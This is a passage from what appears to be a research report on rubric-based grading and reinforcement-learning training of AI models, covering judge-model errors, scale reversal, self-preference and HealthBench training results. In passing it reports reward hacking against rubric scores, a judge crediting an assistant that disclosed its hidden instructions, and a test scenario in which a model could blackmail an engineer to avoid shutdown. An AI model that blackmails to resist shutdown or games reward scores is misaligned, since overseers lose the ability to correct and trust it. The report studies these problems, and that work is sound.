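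Each grader applied a defensible idea of fairness. A polite reply that avoids the task treats the user with respect, but someone whose opponents received a full essay has reason to complain. The two sets of grades aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic read Claude's from the probabilities the model gave to each possible verdict but could only read GPT-5's from its written output. The disagreement is about what even-handedness requires, and it isn't evidence that either grader favors the left or the right.

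Other political tests mostly examine what chatbots tell users. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports that six chatbots handled political questions very differently, some with a clearer partisan slant than others. Grading an argument is a different task from making one, so a slant in a model's answers does not establish a slant in its grades, though it may well have both.

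*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's CITP, used judges from two companies to guard against such a slant. The center had 160 ChatGPT users in five states put the same election questions to their own accounts just before the midterms. A judge from Anthropic and another from OpenAI then rated every answer from -3 (favoring the Democratic side) to +3 (favoring the Republican side). Comparing their ratings can reveal a slant in one judge, but not a slant that both share.

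There is therefore little direct evidence of partisan or cultural bias in judging. The studies of Myna Bolo and of HealthBench in Japan found foreign assumptions in the criteria, which even a perfectly fair judge would have enforced. To test the judge, researchers would need pairs of equally good replies that differ only in the political side they favor or the country they fit, and criteria that mention neither. Such a test would be inexpensive and more informative than another comparison of what chatbots say about elections.

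### Predicting the verdict without the reply

A judge can also misapply clear criteria by paying too little attention to the reply. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in HealthBench. They had four small models answer its questions and a judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decide whether the answers met the criteria. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion alone. The classifier did better than chance, scoring above 0.5 and in some cases above 0.8 on standard measures of accuracy, even after correcting for one verdict being more common than the other.

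A classifier can predict many verdicts correctly from the wording of the criteria even if the judge read every reply with care, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For a small model, "gives specific dosing for factor replacement" is difficult to meet and "uses plain language" is easy. HealthBench also has criteria that describe faults, and some of those faults appear in hardly any replies.

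Bagaria and colleagues recognize that difficulty could explain the result, so they ran two further tests that hold it constant. In one, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote two replies to the same conversation, one meant to meet a criterion and one meant to violate it. A judge should mark the first "met" and the second "not met". Qwen did so in 37.7% of 493 pairs. Random guessing on each reply would get 25% of pairs right, and a judge that was right about each reply 61% of the time, with independent errors, would score about the same as Qwen.

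In the other test, Mistral reversed the meaning of the criterion while the reply stayed the same. Qwen changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for replies written by a Gemma model and 32.2% for replies by a Llama model. Random verdicts would have changed about half the time, so Qwen seems to have kept its first verdict regardless of the criterion.

The second test is a less fair measure of the judge. Bagaria and colleagues expect the verdict to change every time, but two opposite criteria can both be unmet. A reply about back pain that never mentions ibuprofen fails both "recommends ibuprofen" and "advises against ibuprofen", so the correct verdict is "not met" both times. Replies from small models leave a lot out, so this could explain many of the unchanged verdicts. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but a well-written reversal doesn't prevent the problem.

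The larger limitation is the judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. Bagaria and colleagues write that capacity isn't the problem, but they tried no other judge in these tests. Their results give good reason to distrust that judge, but they are weak evidence about GPT-4.1 or anything newer.

### Adding requirements and overlooking them

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 judge models and shows how much the choice of judge matters. Its benchmark, *RuVerBench*, compares the judges' verdicts with people's decisions about whether long AI outputs met individual criteria. Some of the outputs were research reports, averaging about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Others were records of AI agents working on software, averaging about 49,000. Two groups of people independently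 labeled all 2,458 items and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

The table gives some of the results in balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50. This measure averages the share of met criteria that a judge recognizes as met and the share of unmet criteria that it recognizes as unmet.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
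| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| People (average of two groups) | 94.5 | 90.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as old and as large as the judge Bagaria and colleagues used, did little better than guessing on research reports. Qwen3.5-9B, which is much newer but hardly bigger, scored 88. The best judge models did about as well as the people, although the comparison somewhat favors the people because the researchers derived the correct labels from what they had said.

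Peng and colleagues then examined the leading models' mistakes and found two main kinds. Sometimes a judge accepted partial fulfillment, for example by counting a passage on a related subject as meeting the criterion. In other cases, it failed an output for lacking a particular wording or an explanation that the criterion did not require.

One of their examples looks like a third kind, although they don't list it separately. A coding assistant has hidden instructions not to reveal secret keys or mention that rule. When the user asks for a key, the assistant refuses and cites the rule by name. The criterion is whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. It plainly didn't, but the judge marked the criterion as met because the assistant had refused to reveal secrets. The judge seems to have replaced the specific criterion with a general norm about keeping secrets.

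This kind of mistake is easy to miss in an audit because the judge's explanation is true and sounds responsible. It could also happen in HealthBench if a criterion required an emergency warning in the first two sentences and the judge accepted a caring, medically sound reply that gave the warning at the end.

Good judges also make different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two judges' sets of errors was only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. This suggests that the criteria didn't cause most of the errors, because the judges would then have made mistakes on the same ones. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records, where it often treated optional steps as required, but lenient on research reports, where it accepted partial reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a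 judge that is strict on one kind of task will be strict on another.

How strictly to read a criterion is itself a value judgment. The people labeling *RuVerBench* had written instructions to accept paraphrases, require exact numbers and formats, and mark a criterion as met only on positive evidence. Another benchmark could reasonably have its labelers give replies the benefit of the doubt. Instructions to judge models can also change how strictly they read criteria, but not predictably. On a sample of the coding records, telling judges to accept only explicit and complete fulfillment raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge, by 9.2.

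Every judge tested on the coding records lost accuracy when given four or five criteria per call, often by ten points or more. HealthBench avoids this by sending one criterion at a time, and the replies it grades are far shorter than a coding record. Peng and colleagues also removed criteria that called for subjective preference or that nobody could verify. Removals for ambiguity or lack of verifiability came to about 6% of the original pool. Their scores therefore describe judges working with unusually clear criteria. They would probably have removed a criterion about "legitimate viewpoints".

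### When the numbers on the scale matter

Many rubrics ask for a rating instead of a yes or no, and describe what each number means. Whether 5 or 1 stands for "excellent" shouldn't affect the judgment, as long as the rubric makes the meaning clear. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reversing the numbers and leaving the descriptions unchanged. On a five-point scale, a reply that scored 4 before the reversal should score 2 after it, and subtracting the new score from 6 makes the two comparable.

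Judges sometimes give different scores even when nothing has changed, so Kim and colleagues also had each judge repeat the original test. They write $A_{\text{floor}}$ for the share of scores that stayed the same on a plain repeat and $A_{\text{flip}}$ for the share that stayed the same, after conversion, when the scale was reversed. The effect of the reversal is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}.$$

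Here are four of the seven judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries.

| Judge | Same score on a repeat | Same score on the reversed scale | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |

The repeat is important because it shows how often a judge's answers change without the reversal. Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 look equally robust on the reversed scale, but Gemma's answers almost never change otherwise, so the reversal must have caused most of its changes.

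Kim and colleagues tested 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks. The reversal reduced agreement in 34 of them, and by more than 2 percentage points in 30. In 25 of those 30, the drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. The largest drop, 33 percentage points, was on a ten-point scale, where exact agreement is harder to reach. Most of these changes would be small on the original scale, but they can add up. On one benchmark, two of the seven judges ranked a different AI system first after the reversal.

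The reversal tended to have the largest effect on criteria that need an overall impression. For six of the seven judges on SummEval, it affected coherence or relevance most. It had the least effect on consistency, which a judge can check by comparing the summary with the article. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge has to construct its own standard when it has nothing outside the reply to check it against, and that the numbers then influence its judgment more. Safety criteria don't fit this hypothesis, because they were fairly explicit and still among the most affected. If the hypothesis is right, a judge's habits with numbers matter most on the criteria that call for a value judgment.

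Kim and colleagues didn't test yes-or-no verdicts, which HealthBench uses instead of numerical scores. But GPT-4o-mini, the default HealthBench judge in Inspect Evals, showed the largest effect on three of the five benchmarks.

### Judges that grade themselves

Companies often use their own models to grade each other, so a judge that favored its own writing would distort many published scores. This bias is hard to test for, since a strong model may rate its own answer higher because the answer is better.

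Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate the two. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated answers within a quarter of a point as equally good. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted a choice only if the model picked its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline from the rate of these choices. The baseline was how often the model picked one designated answer over another in both orders when neither was its own.

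| Model | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | -22.9 |

Eight of the 20 judge models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. The common belief that judge models favor their own answers therefore held for fewer than half of them. A company that grades its products with its own model may be scoring them unfairly low.

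The sizes of these effects are uncertain because GPT-5 and Gemini, whose scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66, decided which answers were equally good. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, and the automatic method agreed with them on 79.8% of pairs. The researchers chose close cases for that check, so agreement over all pairs may be higher. Still, if GPT-5 and Gemini undervalue something that LongCat does well, LongCat's accurate scores for its own answers would count as bias.

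The baseline cannot remove a judge's general taste in style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. It includes each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one. If the judge consistently prefers one answer, only one of those two entries counts. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge chooses consistently, whatever its taste, and can never exceed 50%. A model that writes long, carefully organized answers and favors such answers when judging would score high on self-preference without recognizing its own work.

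The two explanations have much the same practical effect for someone reading a leaderboard. If a judge rewards the style its developer trained into it, that developer's idea of a good answer becomes part of the standard. The remedies differ, however, because hiding who wrote an answer might reduce bias that comes from recognizing the author, but it doesn't change which style the judge prefers.

None of the 20 models came from OpenAI, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 favors OpenAI's replies on HealthBench. The study's task also differs from HealthBench's, where the judge sees one reply and one criterion. A judge's preference for its own style would have little effect on judging whether a reply mentions fluid resuscitation, but it could matter more for criteria on clarity or tone.

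### When people spell out the standard

A rubric can leave the judge much less to interpret, even on values, if it describes the behavior that earns each score. Dong, Feng and colleagues' *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) uses such rubrics to test which values AI agents act on when two values conflict. Its 4,335 tasks cover 332 values, such as loyalty, fairness and privacy, drawn from psychological questionnaires. The task description doesn't mention the conflict, so the agent's actions reveal its priorities.

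Each task comes with two model solutions, one for each value, and a rubric based on the points where they differ. The rubric has separate items for the two values and doesn't treat either as morally correct. Each item is scored 0, 1 or 2, with a description of observable behavior for each score. A model drafted the rubrics, and psychologists proofread every one and rewrote the items they found unsound.

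A judge working from such a rubric has to decide whether the agent's actions fit a description, which is much easier than deciding what loyalty means. The best judges in *RuVerBench* did about as well as people at checking clear criteria, although those criteria concerned research reports and coding, not values.

Describing behavior this closely moves the value judgment from the judge to the rubric author. Suppose an agent finds that a colleague of the user has made a costly mistake. The criterion "shows loyalty" could mean protecting the colleague or telling the employer. If the rubric gives 2 points for raising the matter with the colleague first, 1 for reporting it with an explanation in the colleague's favor, and 0 for reporting it without one, two careful readers will usually agree on the score. But the item's author has decided that the agent owes loyalty to the colleague, and a judge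 that always matched human graders would be applying that decision.

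## How the score becomes a training target

If developers use a rubric just to compare finished models, the rubric author's decision about what loyalty requires affects only their ranking. Once developers train a model to score higher on the rubric, that decision also affects what the model writes.

A score usually becomes a training target through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned high rewards. The method first worked well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. As Chen and colleagues describe it, open-ended tasks lagged because no program could check their answers, so researchers turned to rubrics. The training algorithm needs only a number, and a judge model with a rubric can produce one for a page of medical advice.

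### One round of training

Suppose researchers train a model on the chest-tightness question and its four criteria. This model, known as the policy, writes several answers to the question. The judge checks every answer against every criterion, and a program adds up the points. Answers A and B below are the same as before, and C and D are new.

| Answer | What it does | Net points | Score | Advantage |
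|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Emergency warning, plain language, false certainty | 5 | 31% | -0.50 |
| B | Questions, plain language | 8 | 50% | +0.36 |
| C | Emergency warning, plain language | 11 | 69% | +1.21 |
| D | Plain language only | 3 | 19% | -1.07 |

The last column comes from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind most of this research. It compares each answer with the others in its group. If the answers have scores $S_1, \dots, S_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

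$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \text{mean}(S_1,\dots,S_G)}{\text{std}(S_1,\dots,S_G)}.$$

The mean here is 42% and the standard deviation is about 22 points. GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. This round therefore pushes the policy away from Answer A, which mentions the hospital, and toward Answer B, which doesn't mention it.

GRPO limits how far one round can move the policy. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the new probability of the token at position $t$ in answer $i$, divided by its old probability. For each token, the algorithm tries to increase

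$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where "clip" holds the ratio within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of 1. Once a token in a good answer has become more likely by that fraction, raising it further earns nothing. Many researchers also add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The policy then writes new answers to other prompts, and the cycle repeats.

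Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update makes Answer A's emergency warning less likely along with its false diagnosis. Answer C gives the warning and scores well, so its update makes the warning more likely. To learn which of the two features lowered A's score, the policy needs comparisons with answers that contain one without the other.

A criterion also has no effect when all the answers in a group score the same on it. All four answers use plain language, so each gets 3 points for it, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. A criterion that no answer meets has no effect either, even if it is worth 10 points. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, point out that the rubric can then identify what the policy lacks but provides no example to learn from. They group criteria into broader abilities, prompt the policy toward the ones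 it seldom shows, and stop prompting as it improves. On science questions, this raised scores by up to 7.43 points over the starting model.

### What the policy is trained to maximize

Taken over all the training prompts, the target is the expected weighted sum of the judge's verdicts. Write $D$ for the collection of prompts, $\pi$ for the policy, $p$ for a prompt and $x$ for an answer. Each prompt has criteria $c_{p,j}$ with weights $w_{p,j}$, and $J$ is 1 if the judge finds a criterion met and 0 if not. With HealthBench's scoring, the target is

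$$T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi(\cdot\mid p)}\left[\frac{\sum_j w_{p,j}\,J(p,x;c_{p,j})}{\sum_{j:\,w_{p,j}>0} w_{p,j}}\right].$$

Value judgments enter through four of these terms: the prompts in $D$, the criteria $c$, the weights $w$ and the judge $J$. The patient's health affects training only as far as these four represent it, because it isn't itself in the formula.

GRPO follows this target with one important change. If a rubric author doubles every weight in the chest-tightness rubric and leaves the denominator alone, every score doubles, and so do the mean's distance from each score and the standard deviation. The advantages stay the same. In general, for any positive $a$ and any $b$,

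$$\frac{(aS_i+b)-\text{mean}(aS+b)}{\text{std}(aS+b)} = \frac{S_i-\text{mean}(S)}{\text{std}(S)}.$$

Changing the weights relative to one another, however, can change which answers the policy learns to write. If the author cuts the penalty for false certainty from 6 points to 2, Answer A's advantage rises from -0.50 to +0.37, and the policy learns to write more answers like A.

An author therefore can't make emergencies count for more in training by using larger point values throughout the emergency rubrics. A group of answers about vitamins whose scores differ by two points produces advantages as large as a group about heart attacks whose scores differ by fifty. Under standard GRPO, the simplest way to give emergencies more influence is to include more emergency conversations. HealthBench has more than two conversations on global health for each one on emergency referrals, and anyone who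 trains on the full set adopts that ratio.

Because of the same algebra, some differences between scoring formulas don't affect training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies how models raise a training score without improving, credits an answer for each fault it avoids and divides by the total of positive and negative points. Under that formula Answer A scores 50% instead of 31% and Answer B 64% instead of 50%, but all four advantages are unchanged. Raising negative scores to zero does affect training. If one answer scores -12% and another -50%, both become 0, and training no longer favors the less dangerous one.

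In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue against adding everything into one total, because they worry that a policy can collect easy points for completeness that mask its failures on accuracy. They trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, using the criteria from one axis at a time, and tested on the other 1,000. Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.788, compared with 0.762 when trained on the usual total. Smaller models also gained a little.

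Lan and colleagues attribute the gain to the wider spread of the scores on individual axes. Across 16 answers to the same prompt, the five axes had variances of 0.16 to 0.20, while the total had a variance of 0.10 and so distinguished less sharply between answers. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes differences in spread, so spread can't be the whole explanation. The method also still requires a choice of priorities, because results depended on the order of the axes.

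### Picking answers to imitate

The score can also select examples for fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers token by token. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, had several models answer each question and a judge score every answer. They kept the best one, provided it cleared a threshold $\tau$:

$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a_k}\{\,S_k \mid S_k > \tau\,\}.$$

Questions were discarded if no answer cleared the threshold. Training on selected answers from other, usually stronger models is a form of distillation, which transfers one model's behavior to another.

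This procedure would keep Answer C from the four chest-tightness answers. The student model would then learn everything in Answer C, including its tone, its length and any medical error that no criterion mentions. The training data also loses the questions that every available model fails, and those may well be the ones on which a patient most needs help.

Li and colleagues took an untuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and fine-tuned it on 30,000 answers selected in this way, across five subject areas. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 44.4. The official version of the same model, which its maker had trained to follow instructions by ordinary means, scored 46.7. Reinforcement learning alone raised the untuned model's score to 66.2, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 69.3.

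Other researchers found less benefit in imitation. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 the rubrics for 3,000 HealthBench conversations and had it write three answers per conversation to satisfy them. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on these 9,000 answers rose from 41.3% to about 52% on the training questions but showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 others. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate the ideal answers that come with most HealthBench conversations. Its score on HealthBench Hard fell from about 0.20 to almost zero.

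Ye and colleagues suspect that the model did worse because the ideal answers contain no step-by-step reasoning. A difference in standards could also have contributed, since physicians writing a rubric list everything a sensible reply might contain, which is more than they include when they reply to a patient. Physicians' own answers met only about a third of the criteria on ClinConsensus, so a model that imitated physicians faithfully would probably get a modest score.

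### Rubrics as Rewards

The company Scale AI published an early test of rubrics in reinforcement learning in July 2025. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

*Rubrics as Rewards* tests two ways of turning a judge's verdicts into a reward. The explicit method checks each criterion separately and computes a weighted average. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which reward the answer for avoiding a fault. The implicit method shows the judge the whole rubric and asks for one rating from 1 to 10. The implicit method did best overall, but its reward is harder to inspect because the judge settles conflicts between criteria itself.

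In the main experiment, a model generated the rubrics, and the training questions came from outside HealthBench. The policy trained with the implicit method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues then trained on 3,500 conversations from HealthBench itself and tested on another 1,000.

| Training method | Score on the 1,000 test conversations |
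|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' own, even though the test used the physicians' criteria. But the best model-written rubrics depended on reference answers that practitioners had approved. Without those answers, the advantage over a simple comparison with the reference answer almost disappeared.

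Gunjal and colleagues also removed parts of the rubrics to see what each part contributed. The full rubrics gave a score of 37.2%, and removing the pitfalls did not change it. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

This is only weak evidence that the weights, which can reverse the ranking of Answers A and B, hardly matter in training. What appears to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in one of Gunjal and colleagues' comparisons and 37.2% in another, so a difference of a point or two may be chance. They also suspect that the model that wrote the pitfalls did it badly, because anticipating a policy's most dangerous mistakes takes clinical experience. The average over 1,000 conversations would also hide a shift in priorities. A policy that gave more emergency warnings could reach the same score as one that asked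 more questions, yet treat a patient with chest tightness quite differently.

### When the policy is its own judge

Judging every criterion is slow. Ye and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt, with about 11 criteria each, so a batch of 32 prompts needed about 1,400 verdicts before the policy could be updated. Judging took 70% to 80% of the time for each training step, so they dropped the separate judge and had the policy grade its own answers against the physicians' criteria. This cut the time per step by up to 30%.

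They trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the Hard subset, then had GPT-4.1 grade its answers on the 1,000 Hard ones.

| Model | HealthBench Hard score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| o3 | 0.32 |
| Trained with a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B as judge | 0.446 |
| GPT-5 | 0.462 |
| Trained as its own judge | 0.500 |

A policy that grades its own answers leniently can still improve under GRPO. Training uses only the differences between answers in a group, so equal generosity to every answer cancels out. Qwen3-32B was lenient from the start, giving its own untrained answers 0.288 where GPT-4.1 gave them 0.147. Because all the answers in a group come from the same policy, self-preference probably matters less here than when a judge compares its own writing with another model's. The policy's agreement with physicians also didn't decline during training.

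The improvement was uneven across the five axes. Completeness and context awareness rose considerably, but the answers grew longer and communication quality fell. Ye and colleagues describe the later answers as less concise, clear and readable. Far more of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness than communication, so the policy learned roughly what the criteria rewarded. OpenAI later introduced a length penalty. At the rate for HealthBench Hard, the trained model would lose its lead over GPT-5 if its answers were about 500 characters longer than GPT-5's.

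In Ye and colleagues' self-rewarding training, physicians still wrote every criterion and set every weight, and the policy only graded responses against those criteria. The gains were smaller when the researchers replaced the HealthBench data with synthetic training data.

### Rubrics written by models

Physicians' time is expensive, so many researchers have models write the rubrics as well. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) describes giving GPT-4.1 a question and a good answer and having it write HealthBench-like criteria from them. If the dataset has no good answer, GPT-4.1 writes one first. In that case, the standard is whatever GPT-4.1 included in its own answer, broken into items, plus the aspects of quality that the researchers' prompt told it to cover.

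Li and colleagues' RubricHub contains about 110,000 questions, more than a quarter of them medical. To avoid depending on one model and its blind spots, which they call "perspective bias", the researchers had several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, write criteria for each question. They gave the models general principles to guide them. A model then merged the lists and added criteria for whatever made two high-scoring answers exceptional. Medical questions have more than 30 criteria on average.

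Who wrote the rubrics made a large difference. When Li and colleagues kept the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* but replaced the rubrics with their own, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. Their best model reached 69.3, above GPT-5's 67.2, but scored 58.5 to GPT-5's 85.7 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. So a fairly small model can learn to meet HealthBench's criteria better than a much more knowledgeable one. This probably reflects both better habits in answering patients and skill at covering checklists.

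Other projects draw more directly on criteria written by physicians. For *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) grouped similar criteria from HealthBench's health-data conversations, cleaned up the groups by hand, and condensed them into 29 general criteria. For each new question, a model selects the criteria that apply, about 11 or 12 on average. All are weighted equally, which discards the physicians' judgments of their importance. Used as a training reward, these criteria worked about as well as the physicians' full rubrics on similar questions, though each result comes from a single training run.

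Much depends on the model that decides which criteria apply. GPT-5 scored 0.486 on the health-data conversations when Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues put all 29 criteria in its prompt, and 0.597 when they included only the selected ones.

Lyu and colleagues had three physicians choose the better of two answers to each of 7,034 medical questions. GPT-5.1 then drafted criteria to fit the majority's choice, one physician corrected the draft, and another checked the corrections. The physicians were unanimous on only 55% of questions, so the rubrics for the rest were built to justify one side of a disagreement. The share of unanimous votes implies that any two physicians agreed about 70% of the time, while physicians agreed with the original users' own preferences only 60% to 64% of the time. A policy trained on these rubrics learns the physicians' preferences where they differ from the users'.

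The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours and cost $15,173. That is about five and a half minutes of combined physician time per question, which leaves little time to reconsider a list of 7 to 20 criteria. Lyu and colleagues also distilled the finished rubrics into 119 reusable principles, which GPT-5.1 can use to write rubrics for new questions.

Training the same small model on each kind of rubric gave these results. The last column is from LLMEval-Med, a separate medical test.

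| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from the 119 principles | 51.1 | 80.7 |

Physicians' revisions added about four points on HealthBench. Lyu and colleagues write that the revisions also made safety-critical behavior more consistent, but the unrevised drafts did better on the safety and ethics questions.

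The four projects leave people in charge of different parts of the target.

| Project | Prompts | Criteria | Weights | Judge in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding training | HealthBench | Physicians | Physicians | The policy |
| RubricHub | Public datasets | Several models | Models | gpt-oss-120B |
| Health-SCORE | HealthBench | Condensed from physicians' criteria; a model selects | Equal | A language model |
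| ClinAlign | Questions from online users | GPT-5.1, revised by physicians | None in the rubric format | Qwen3-32B |

### Can models tell which criteria matter?

A model can list hundreds of plausible criteria, so the harder task is choosing among them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) studied this in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, using legal and financial reviews of companies and suppliers. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the documents for four tasks and had it search them in five ways for things a good report should cover. It produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task. Senior professionals had written 58 to 73 criteria per task, and the model's candidates covered 87.6% of the professionals' criteria.

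An automatic ranking then picked the top 60 candidates, roughly as many as an expert would write. These covered only 34.9% of the experts' criteria. Someone who already knew the experts' list could have picked 60 from the same pool and covered the full 87.6%.

The crude ranking method accounts for some of this gap. It favored candidates that resembled many others in the pool, so it tended to select the same idea several times and pass over unusual ones. A second test gives more direct evidence about language models. It used a model to remove unnecessary criteria from the pool, which lowered a combined measure of coverage and relevance by about 0.10 because the model also removed useful ones.

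The criteria also varied with the method. On two tasks, a rubric that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a single request covered 82.9% of the experts' criteria, the five-way search covered 89.5%, and the two together covered 93.4%. Each method found requirements that the other missed, although both used the same model. Evidence on how much different models disagree is weaker. When Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without reference answers, the policies trained on those rubrics scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, but similar scores can come from quite different criteria.

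Karkehabadi and colleagues used a model to judge whether two criteria meant the same thing, and no person checked its judgments. The experts' lists are also selections, and another senior lawyer might have kept some of the criteria the model proposed. But if a model's selection of criteria becomes the reward, the policy learns the priorities in that selection, whether or not an expert would share them.

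### What is known about the laboratories

Gunjal, Ye, Lan and their respective colleagues have all trained models on HealthBench. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (August 2026) did the same, using 2,000 conversations for training, 500 for validation and 2,500 for testing. GPT-4.1 supplied the reward. The models trained this way are mostly small open models, and their makers describe the training openly.

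Much less is public about the large commercial models. OpenAI and Anthropic both report HealthBench scores, but a reported score doesn't show that a company trained on the benchmark. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who built HealthBench Professional, hope it will help the field track progress and build systems that clinicians can trust, but that goal leaves open how developers pursue it.

A company could let the score influence a model without using it as a reward. It might release whichever of several versions scores best, or write new training data for the themes on which a model does badly. Either would favor the kind of answer HealthBench scores highly, though more weakly than reinforcement learning on its rubrics would. Companies probably do some of this with any benchmark they publish, but that is an inference.

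Training on a test can also make the test less informative. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic involving a test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, used a judge model to keep only the transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Misbehavior on the test fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning in the training transcripts.

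But training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well on the original test and better on the audits. Kutasov and colleagues call direct training on the test risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They make an exception for narrow problems, where the test covers nearly everything that matters.

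HealthBench's 5,000 conversations can't cover everything patients ask, so it isn't a narrow problem in that sense. Most studies that train on it also test on other HealthBench conversations, whose criteria come from the same group of physicians. A gain there shows that the policy can handle new questions of the same kind, but a benchmark from elsewhere is a better check. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues found that their criteria also produced the best-scoring policies on CSEDB, a Chinese test of clinical safety and effectiveness, and Lyu and colleagues' models improved on LLMEval-Med. But both tests use experts' checklists and a judge model, so a policy that had only learned to mention whatever a checklist might contain would probably do well on them too.

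## What training does to judge errors and rubric gaps

A policy's rubric score can rise without its answers getting better. The judge may credit an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the criteria but be bad in a way the rubric doesn't cover. For example, if a reply about chest tightness says only that chest symptoms have many causes and that some need prompt care, a judge makes a mistake if it counts this as saying when to seek emergency care. Another reply might give a proper emergency warning and then make three false claims about aspirin. If no criterion covers false claims, that reply's score is too high even though every verdict is correct.

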